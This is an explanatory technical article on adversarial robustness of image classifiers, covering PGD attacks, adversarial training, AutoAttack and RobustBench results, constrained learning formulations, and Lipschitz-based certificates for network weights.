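# Adversarial robustness as a constraint on the learning problem or on the network's weights

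## Adversarial examples and robust training

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. A designer can try to prevent such failures by limiting the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, for instance by capping their size. Another option is to leave the weights free and require that the network's average error, over all the inputs it might receive, stay below a set level.

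### Expected loss and sample loss

A network with weights $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$. The input $x$ is an image, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The output $f_\theta(x)$ is a list of $K$ probabilities, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ scores the output against the correct label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 at $p_y = 0.9$ and about 4.6 at $p_y = 0.01$.

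Inputs and labels come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which nobody knows. What a designer wants to make small is the expected loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

the average over everything that $\mathcal{D}$ could produce. What a designer actually has is a sample of $N$ labelled examples, so training minimizes the average loss on those:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i).$$

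This procedure is called empirical risk minimization. In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss on them changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A large network can memorize its training examples and bring its average loss on them near zero while the expected loss stays high, so researchers report accuracy on test images held back from training. Even a test set gives only an estimate of the expected loss. The loss on unaltered inputs is called the nominal or clean loss.

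### Perturbations and the robust loss

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that lies close to a correctly classified input $x$ but that the network misclassifies. The perturbation set $\Delta$ defines "close" by listing every change $\delta$ that the adversary may make. It is usually a ball, $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$. The size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and its Euclidean length in the $\ell_2$ norm. The common benchmark setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on its 0-to-255 scale.

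The damage an attack can do depends on its radius, $\varepsilon$, which is the most it may change any pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a one-step attack reduced the test accuracy of their ordinarily trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 99.2% to 6.4%.

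The robust loss at an input is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause there:

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta(x),y) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y).$$

Since $\delta = 0$ belongs to $\Delta$, the robust loss is never below the nominal loss. An upper bound on the robust loss also bounds the loss for every perturbation in $\Delta$. If the robust cross-entropy at $x$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has probability above one half under every such perturbation, so none of them produces an adversarial example at $x$.

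### Projected gradient descent

Computing the robust loss is a constrained optimization problem, in which one maximizes the loss over $\delta$ subject to the condition $\delta\in\Delta$. Any $\delta$ that meets this condition is called a feasible point. A projection replaces a $\delta$ outside $\Delta$ with the nearest feasible point. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this takes a single formula for the usual balls. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, one clips every coordinate of $\delta$ to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For the $\ell_2$ ball, one shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

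Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this projection to search for a harmful perturbation. Despite the name it climbs, because the adversary wants a high loss. It starts from a random point in $\Delta$, keeps the weights fixed, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, which gives the direction and rate of change for every pixel value.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry. Among all steps that change no pixel by more than $\eta$, the step along the signs gains the most if the loss is locally linear.
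3. Add $\eta$ times these signs to $\delta$.
4. Project the result back onto $\Delta$.

In one line, with $\Pi_\Delta$ for the projection:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using seven attack steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, both measured in pixel levels. A pixel already shifted by $+7$ whose gradient is positive moves to $+9$, and the projection brings it back to $+8$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

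Every point that PGD returns is feasible, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over $\Delta$. It can easily be lower, because the loss is not concave in $\delta$ and gradient steps may settle on a low peak. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the robust loss, and the accuracy measured under a PGD attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. With a more thorough search, the measured accuracy of the robustly trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 93.2% (40 steps from one starting point) to 89.3% (100 steps from 20 starting points).

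How close PGD comes to finding the worst-case perturbation is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) are less optimistic in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. They argue that training a network is easier to optimize because the network has far more free parameters than it needs, an advantage that a search over perturbations lacks.

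Croce and Hein found a more mundane way for PGD to fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities. When the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ rounds to 1, all the other $p_i$ round to 0, and the gradient vanishes. Multiplying every logit by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. One 2019 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy still had 79.67% after a gradient attack on the cross-entropy. A set of more varied attacks brought it down to 40.22%. The network's apparent robustness was largely an arithmetic artefact.

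### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the robust loss where the nominal loss used to be:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. Each training step takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each one, and updates the weights on the perturbed copies as if they were ordinary data. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in standard training.

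It isn't obvious that this update lowers the robust loss, since the worst $\delta$ changes when $\theta$ changes. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at a fixed $\delta$ gives a descent direction for the robust loss if the loss is continuously differentiable and that $\delta$ is a true maximizer. Neither condition holds for the networks in use, because they contain functions with kinks and PGD only approximates the maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but justify the method by observing that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Adversarial training in this form is therefore a heuristic with a good record, and it doesn't prove that the network is robust on any particular input.

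Adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner attack and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against FGSM at large $\varepsilon$, it overfitted to the narrow set of examples that this one-step attack produces and remained vulnerable to PGD. Network size matters because separating whole balls around the data points takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every input.

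### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because any attack yields only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a defence looks best when its designer tests it with a weak or badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the tuning out of the designer's hands. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
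- the same search with a different loss, which divides the gap between the top logits by another difference of logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein's ensemble counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. They ran it on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

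RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models and ranks them. Its CIFAR-10 list for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 included these entries on 2 April 2026 (in the network names, the first number is the depth and the second the width):

| Entry | Rank | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
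| The same network with the MeanSparse operator | 2 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 9 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 67.73% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 79 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Five-layer network trained for provable robustness | 92 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 99 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leading network was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

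The last column exists because AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable evaluation to date, but the leaderboard's own paper, *RobustBench*, invites adaptive attacks, which are written with one particular defence in mind. For example, MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack it appears to gain 1.57 points over the unmodified leader, but under an attack that works around the operator it falls 0.61 points behind. The robust accuracy of another entry, which includes a layer based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

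The five-layer network is far less robust than the others, but its robust accuracy is known more precisely. A proof shows that at least 32.24% of the test images are safe, so its true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. For the first-place network, the leaderboard gives an upper bound of 73.71% but no proven lower bound.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a later preprint from September, reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a defence that includes randomness and uses no adversarial training. The test was a variant of AutoAttack for randomized models, which averages each gradient over 20 runs. The figure is self-reported and was measured under a different protocol from the leaderboard's main column. Past results for randomized defences are also a reason for caution. When Croce and Hein tested nine randomized configurations, all nine fell below their reported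 accuracy, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The table also shows the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, standard training gives 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy, and the best adversarial training gives 92.16% and 67.73%. The 2.62-point loss in clean accuracy is small compared with the gain in robust accuracy, though the adversarial training was helped by 20 million synthetic images.

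The typical loss of clean accuracy is larger. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images, with individual gaps from 0.11 to 15.76 points. More than half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no published figure exists for the exact one, but the 41 exact matches give a similar average of 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the mean gap was 17.47 points. The gap has narrowed over the years but has not closed. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that calls the conflict between accuracy and robustness inherent, as well as later work that claims to reconcile the two.

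Adversarial training gives a designer no direct control over this price. Robey and colleagues therefore state the acceptable level of clean performance as a condition:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\rho.$$

This is again a constrained optimization problem, but the unknown is now $\theta$, and a feasible point is a set of weights whose expected nominal loss is at most $\rho$. For a perturbation, one can check feasibility by measuring $\delta$ and restore it by clipping. One can similarly check a cap on the norms of the weights, which limits how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). One cannot check the condition on the expected loss directly, because it depends on the unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and a sample gives only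 an estimate. There is also no formula for the nearest $\theta$ that satisfies the condition. Robey and colleagues handle it indirectly by attaching an adjustable coefficient, called a multiplier, to the constraint.

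## Where a constraint can be placed

A constraint on a classifier can apply to its weights, to the activations or outputs it computes at each input, to its average losses on the training sample, or to its expected losses under the data distribution. This choice determines whether anyone can check the constraint exactly and what the constraint implies about the classifier's behaviour.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, write a learning problem with requirements in this general form:

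$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of weights that training may choose from, and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the ordinary data distribution. Each of the $m$ requirements has its own loss $\ell_i$, limit $c_i$ and distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$, which might describe adversarially perturbed inputs or a subgroup of the population that a fair classifier must not neglect. A restriction on the weights belongs in the definition of $\Theta$. Chamon and colleagues point out that training can impose such a restriction directly by projection, whereas the $m$ requirements "cannot even be evaluated".

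### Weights and outputs

A parameter constraint is a condition on $\theta$ alone. Common examples are a cap on the Euclidean norm, $\|\theta\|_2\le c$, and a cap on the sum of absolute values, $\|\theta\|_1\le c$. Checking either one takes simple arithmetic on the weights and no data. If a gradient step carries the weights past the cap, training moves them to the nearest point that satisfies it, as PGD does with a perturbation that has left $\Delta$.

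For the Euclidean norm, the projection shrinks all weights by the same factor. The weights $(3,4)$ have length 5, so a cap of 2 turns them into $(1.2,1.6)$. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the projection subtracts the same amount from every absolute value and stops at zero. The weights $(2,-1)$ become $(1.5,-0.5)$ under a cap of 2 and $(1,0)$ under a cap of 1. Small weights therefore tend to become zero, and Chamon and colleagues list the $\ell_1$ cap as a sparsity constraint.

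A cap on the norms of a network's weights limits how much its output can change when its input changes. This limit holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. It doesn't make the classifier accurate, though, since a network whose weights are all zero satisfies every norm cap and gives the same output for every picture.

An output constraint is a condition that the network's output, or its activations (the numbers its intermediate units compute), must meet at each input. Most classifiers already have one in their last step, the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials. The $K$ outputs are therefore positive and add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

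Running the network on a single input shows whether the output satisfies a constraint there. There are too many possible images to check each one this way, so a general guarantee needs either a proof or an architecture that cannot produce a forbidden output, such as a network with a constraint layer. Even then, the guarantee covers only the constraint itself. For example, a softmax layer ensures that the outputs form a valid probability distribution, but that distribution can still put probability 0.99 on the wrong class.

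Robustness can itself be an output constraint, which requires the prediction at $x+\delta$ to equal the prediction at $x$ for every $\delta\in\Delta$. This constrains the outputs at infinitely many inputs, so neither running the network on a few of them nor a failed PGD attack proves that the constraint holds. A classifier can also satisfy the constraint and still be wrong, as one that always predicts "cat" satisfies it at every input.

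### Average and expected losses

Limits on losses take the correct labels into account. On a training sample, the constraint is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\le c.$$

A constraint on the nominal loss can be checked exactly by running the network once on each example. The robust loss is harder to check because PGD gives only a lower bound on it. If the limit is 0.5 and the average loss under PGD is 0.4, the true average robust loss could still be 0.6.

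Enforcing a limit on the sample loss is harder than enforcing a norm cap. The loss of a neural network is a complicated, non-convex function of its weights, so the weights can't be projected onto the set that satisfies the limit, and Chamon and colleagues warn that even finding one $\theta$ in that set may be difficult. If training does find one, the limit is only known to hold on those $N$ examples, which the network may have memorized.

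A statistical constraint limits the expected loss instead, so it concerns new inputs from the same distribution. For the cross-entropy, one can translate such a limit into an error rate. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so the error rate times $\log 2$ cannot exceed the expected loss:

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}{\log 2}.$$

An expected nominal loss of 0.1 means that the network misclassifies at most 14.4% of new inputs. By the same argument, an expected robust loss of 0.1 means that an adversary can cause an error on at most 14.4% of them. The bound doesn't identify the vulnerable inputs, and it no longer holds if the data distribution changes.

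The bound is also loose. An expected loss of 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of only about 28%, while the network that Robey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the limit $\rho=0.5$ reached 86.0% on clean test images.

The expected loss is unknown, so training has to use samples. Under certain assumptions, learning theory can bound the gap between a sample average and the expectation. Replacing every expectation with a sample average and solving the resulting problem usually works when there are no constraints, but Chamon and colleagues construct a small constrained problem in which it fails with probability one, however large the sample.

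Their example has only two candidate weight vectors, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, with expected losses of $1/16$ and $1/8$. The constraints involve a random quantity $\tau$, which is uniform between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and so has an expected value of zero. Under the true distribution, $\tau$ drops out, and the constraints reduce to $\theta_1\ge 1$ and $\theta_2\le 1$. Both candidates satisfy them, so the best choice is $(1,1)$. On a sample, the average $\bar\tau$ takes the place of the expected value, and the constraints become

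$$\theta_1\ge 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_2\le 1+\bar\tau\,\theta_1.$$

The candidate $(1,1)$ violates the condition on $\theta_1$ if $\bar\tau$ is positive and the condition on $\theta_2$ if $\bar\tau$ is negative. The sample problem therefore always selects $(1,0)$, which has twice the expected loss. More data brings $\bar\tau$ closer to zero, but it equals zero with probability zero, so $(1,1)$ remains excluded.

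The trouble arises because $(1,1)$ meets both requirements with equality. One could loosen each sample limit from $c_i$ to $c_i+\xi$, and in this example any $\xi$ at least as large as $|\bar\tau|$ would readmit $(1,1)$. But Chamon and colleagues note that good estimates of the necessary $\xi$ are rarely available. If $\xi$ is too large, the loosened problem can admit weights that achieve a lower loss by violating the original requirement. Without loosening, the sample problem may have no solution even though the true problem has one.

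### A linear example

For a linear classifier, one can work out by hand how constraints on the weights relate to constraints on the expected loss. Finding the worst perturbation is usually difficult, but Robey (2024) mentions linear models with a convex loss as an exception in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes a revised version of the paper on semi-infinite learning.

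Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the worst choice is $\delta_i=-y\,\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. Each coordinate then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which gives

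$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

With $w=(2,-1)$, $b=-0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, we have $\|w\|_1=3$, so the worst perturbation lowers every margin by 0.3. The point $x=(0.7,0.2)$ with label $+1$ has a margin of $1.4-0.2-0.2=1$, which falls to 0.7 when the perturbation moves the point to $(0.6,0.3)$. The point $(0.3,0.2)$ with the same label has a margin of 0.2. The same perturbation moves it to $(0.2,0.3)$, where the margin is $-0.1$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

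Consider two data distributions, one where every point has a margin of 1 under these weights and one where every point has a margin of 0.2. The parameter constraint is $\|w\|_1\le 3$, and the statistical constraint is an expected robust loss of at most 0.5. The loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the two-class cross-entropy. It decreases as the margin grows, so the robust loss is the loss at the worst-case margin. The table also includes the classifier with $w$ and $b$ multiplied by 10.

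| Weights | Clean margin | Worst-case margin | Robust loss | $\lVert w\rVert_1\le 3$ | Expected robust loss $\le 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=(2,-1)$, $b=-0.2$ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| $w=(2,-1)$, $b=-0.2$ | 0.2 | $-0.1$ | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| $w=(20,-10)$, $b=-2$ | 10 | 7 | 0.001 | No | Yes |
| $w=(20,-10)$, $b=-2$ | 2 | $-1$ | 1.31 | No | No |

A network can satisfy both constraints, either one alone, or neither, so neither constraint implies the other. The same weights are robust on data with margins of 1 but fail on data with margins of 0.2, so no condition on the weights alone can distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises $\|w\|_1$ from 3 to 30 but changes no decision on any input, perturbed or not.

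Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to $\|w\|_1$, which equals the point's $\ell_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary. This distance is about 0.33 for the points with margin 1 and about 0.07 for those with margin 0.2, so an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can push only the nearer points across the boundary. Multiplying the weights by 10 scales the margin and the norm equally, so these distances don't change.

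A norm cap is still useful when combined with a margin. If $\|w\|_1\le 3$ and a correctly classified point has a margin above 0.3, no perturbation with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can change that point's classification. Lipschitz certificates apply the same reasoning to deep networks.

The loss column shows that expected loss is not a perfect measure of robustness either. On the data with the larger margins, both classifiers make the same decisions, yet their robust losses are 0.40 and 0.001. A stricter limit of 0.3 would reject the smaller weights and accept the larger ones. This is because cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a limit on it constrains both.

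### Two statistical formulations

There are two natural ways to build a statistical constraint into robust training. Write $L_{\text{nom}}(\theta)$ for the expected nominal loss and $L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$ for the expected robust loss. Robey and colleagues minimize $L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$ subject to $L_{\text{nom}}(\theta)\le\rho$, so the requirement in their problem is good performance on clean data, although their subject is robustness. A designer can also limit the robust loss and minimize the nominal loss,

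$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{nom}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le c.$$

Chamon and colleagues' general problem suits this second arrangement, with the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$ in the objective and a distribution of adversarial perturbations in a constraint. Robey writes in the thesis that the theory and algorithms for the nominal limit also apply when the objective and constraint are swapped.

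Three made-up networks illustrate the relation between the two problems:

| Network | Expected nominal loss | Expected robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| R | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With a nominal limit of $\rho=0.5$, P and Q qualify, and Q is chosen because its robust loss is lower. With a robust limit of $c=2$, Q and R qualify, and Q is chosen again because its nominal loss is lower. Either problem can select any of the three networks if the limit is varied. The practical difference is which loss the designer has to limit in advance. If the designer requires a robust loss of at most 1.0, no network qualifies, and the constrained problem has no solution.

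The choice of which loss to constrain matters because meeting the requirements often takes priority over performance in constrained problems, as Chamon and colleagues observe. They give the example of a classifier that must be fair, which is of no practical use if it fails the fairness requirement, however accurate it is. A company that cannot accept a drop in everyday accuracy would limit the nominal loss, while one whose system must withstand a specified attack would limit the robust loss.

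A limit on the robust loss is also stronger than the same limit on the nominal loss. The robust loss is never below the nominal loss, so $L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le c$ implies $L_{\text{nom}}(\theta)\le c$, but a limit on the nominal loss doesn't bound the robust loss. When Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a strict nominal limit of $\rho=0.1$, it reached 93.0% accuracy on clean images but only 1.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their objective still favoured robustness, but the nominal limit allowed almost none.

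The nominal limit is easier to monitor during training, because its sample version can be computed from the unperturbed examples without running an attack.

### Earlier constrained methods

Robey and colleagues say the statistical constraint departs from earlier work on constrained deep learning. They cite eight works and claim that all of them constrain one "parameterization", for example by limiting a network's weights, and put no constraint on the statistical problem itself. Robey repeats the claim in the thesis.

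Some of the eight methods constrain something other than the network's weights. Frerix, Nießner and Cremers, for instance, impose linear inequalities on a network's activations. *OptNet*, by Amos and Kolter, makes an optimization problem one of the network's layers, and Agrawal and colleagues do something similar with convex optimization problems. These methods restrict what the network computes for each input but don't limit the size of its weights.

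The claim is easier to defend if "parameterization" means the whole way weights determine a function. Adding a constraint layer changes this, because the same weights now produce a different function. The layer still doesn't limit an expected loss, which is the contrast Robey and colleagues want to draw.

Their claim is about those eight works and does not extend to constrained learning in general. Chamon and colleagues trace the use of statistical constraints back at least to Neyman and Pearson, whose classical test minimizes the chance of missing a real effect while capping the rate of false alarms. They also cite research on rate-constrained learning, which limits how often a classifier makes a certain kind of decision and has applications in fairness. Some of this research provides guarantees for new data, though often only for specific models or algorithms, or for solutions that choose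 at random among several classifiers. Chamon and colleagues claim to contribute a guarantee that covers a much larger class of problems, including ones with non-convex losses.

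## Constraints on the weights

Capping a network's weights bounds its Lipschitz constant, which guarantees robustness wherever the margin is large enough. For a linear classifier, the margin and the norm of the weights give the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, the same reasoning gives only a lower bound, often far below the true distance, and most of the methods below try to tighten this bound.

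### The Lipschitz certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of logits that the network computes for $x$. The softmax step that follows never changes their order, so one can ignore it here. The map $F$ has $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }\delta.$$

Suppose class $y$ has the highest logit at $x$, exceeding the second highest by a margin $M$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$ changes the prediction.

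To see why, write $d=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ for the change in the logits and pick any other class $j$. The lead of $y$ over $j$ changes by $d_y-d_j$. If the squares of two numbers add up to $r^2$, the numbers differ by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, which happens when they are equal and opposite. Therefore

$$|d_y-d_j|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{d_y^2+d_j^2}\le\sqrt2\,\|d\|_2\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The lead is at least $M$ to begin with, so $y$ stays ahead of every other class while $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2<M$.

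Suppose a network with Lipschitz bound $L=2$ gives three classes logits of 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0. The margin between the top two is 1.4, so no perturbation with a Euclidean length below $1.4/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.49$ changes the prediction. With $L=20$, this limit would fall to 0.049. Since $L$ depends only on the weights, a designer computes it once, and finding the margin for each new image then takes a single run of the network.

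The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the worst case, in which the leading logit falls exactly as fast as the competing logit rises. Bounding the difference $F_y-F_j$ directly for each pair of classes often gives a smaller constant, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses this to certify larger radii.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) maps the area around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one with $L\le1$, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

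### The product of layer norms

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable in practice, so designers bound it layer by layer. If one function stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. A layer $Wx+b$ has as its constant the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector and also the largest singular value of $W$. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance. For a plain stack of such layers,

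$$L\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_l\|_2.$$

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) extends this to residual blocks, which add their input to the output of a few layers. The bound for a block is 1 plus the product for those layers.

The product bound can be far too large. For example, a first layer $\operatorname{diag}(10,0.1)$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and a second layer $\operatorname{diag}(0.1,10)$ does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound allows for both layers stretching the same direction the most, but here the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches. At a margin of 1.4, the true constant certifies a radius of 0.99, while the product bound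 certifies only 0.0099.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small convolutional network. After ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. A search can miss the steepest point, so the true ratio may be lower. The median certified radius was 0.012, although an attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the prediction. When they retrained the network with a loss that includes the bound, the ratio dropped to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The looseness therefore depends on the weights, and training can find weights that make the bound much tighter.

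Even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate a network's sensitivity to changes in real images, because it covers every possible input, including noise that resembles no photograph. Some methods require smoothness only on the data distribution, which makes the constraint statistical.

### Measuring a layer's norm

Gouk and colleagues note that a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest absolute row sum under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and its largest absolute column sum under the $\ell_1$ norm. Both can be computed exactly in time proportional to the number of weights.

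Power iteration is the usual way to estimate the spectral norm of $W$. It starts with a random vector $u$, repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top Wu$, and estimates the norm as $\|Wu\|_2/\|u\|_2$. Each round turns $u$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. For $W=\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$, whose spectral norm is 2, starting at $u=(1,1)$ gives an estimate of 1.58 before the first round, 1.96 after it and 1.997 after the second.

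A convolution is also a matrix, but it is too large to write out. Gouk and colleagues compute its norm without writing it out, by applying the convolution and its transpose to a single image-sized array. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, this adds about as much computation to training as one more example in each batch. An older shortcut rearranges the convolution's coefficients into a small matrix and uses that matrix's norm instead. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms on random examples and found that they were very different.

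Power iteration approaches the norm from below. The certificate divides by $L$, so an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. Stopping at 1.58 in the example would inflate the radius by 27%. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that an attacker can exploit such errors in existing software. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a certifier declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images robust at radius 1.58, although more than the remaining 1.58% of images had adversarial examples within that radius.

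Tsuzuku and colleagues' remedy is to add an error term that makes the estimate of the norm an upper bound with high probability. With 128 random starts, the chance of failure drops below $10^{-12}$. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct with the verification language Dafny.

### Penalties and margin training

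The oldest way to keep weights small is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. A spectral-norm penalty instead adds the layers' spectral norms. Both are heuristics, because the norms can still grow large if that lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. One can still compute a certificate for the trained network, but one can't know before training whether the certified radii will be large enough to be useful.

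Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push every singular value of each weight matrix towards 1. After each ordinary gradient step they apply

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W.$$

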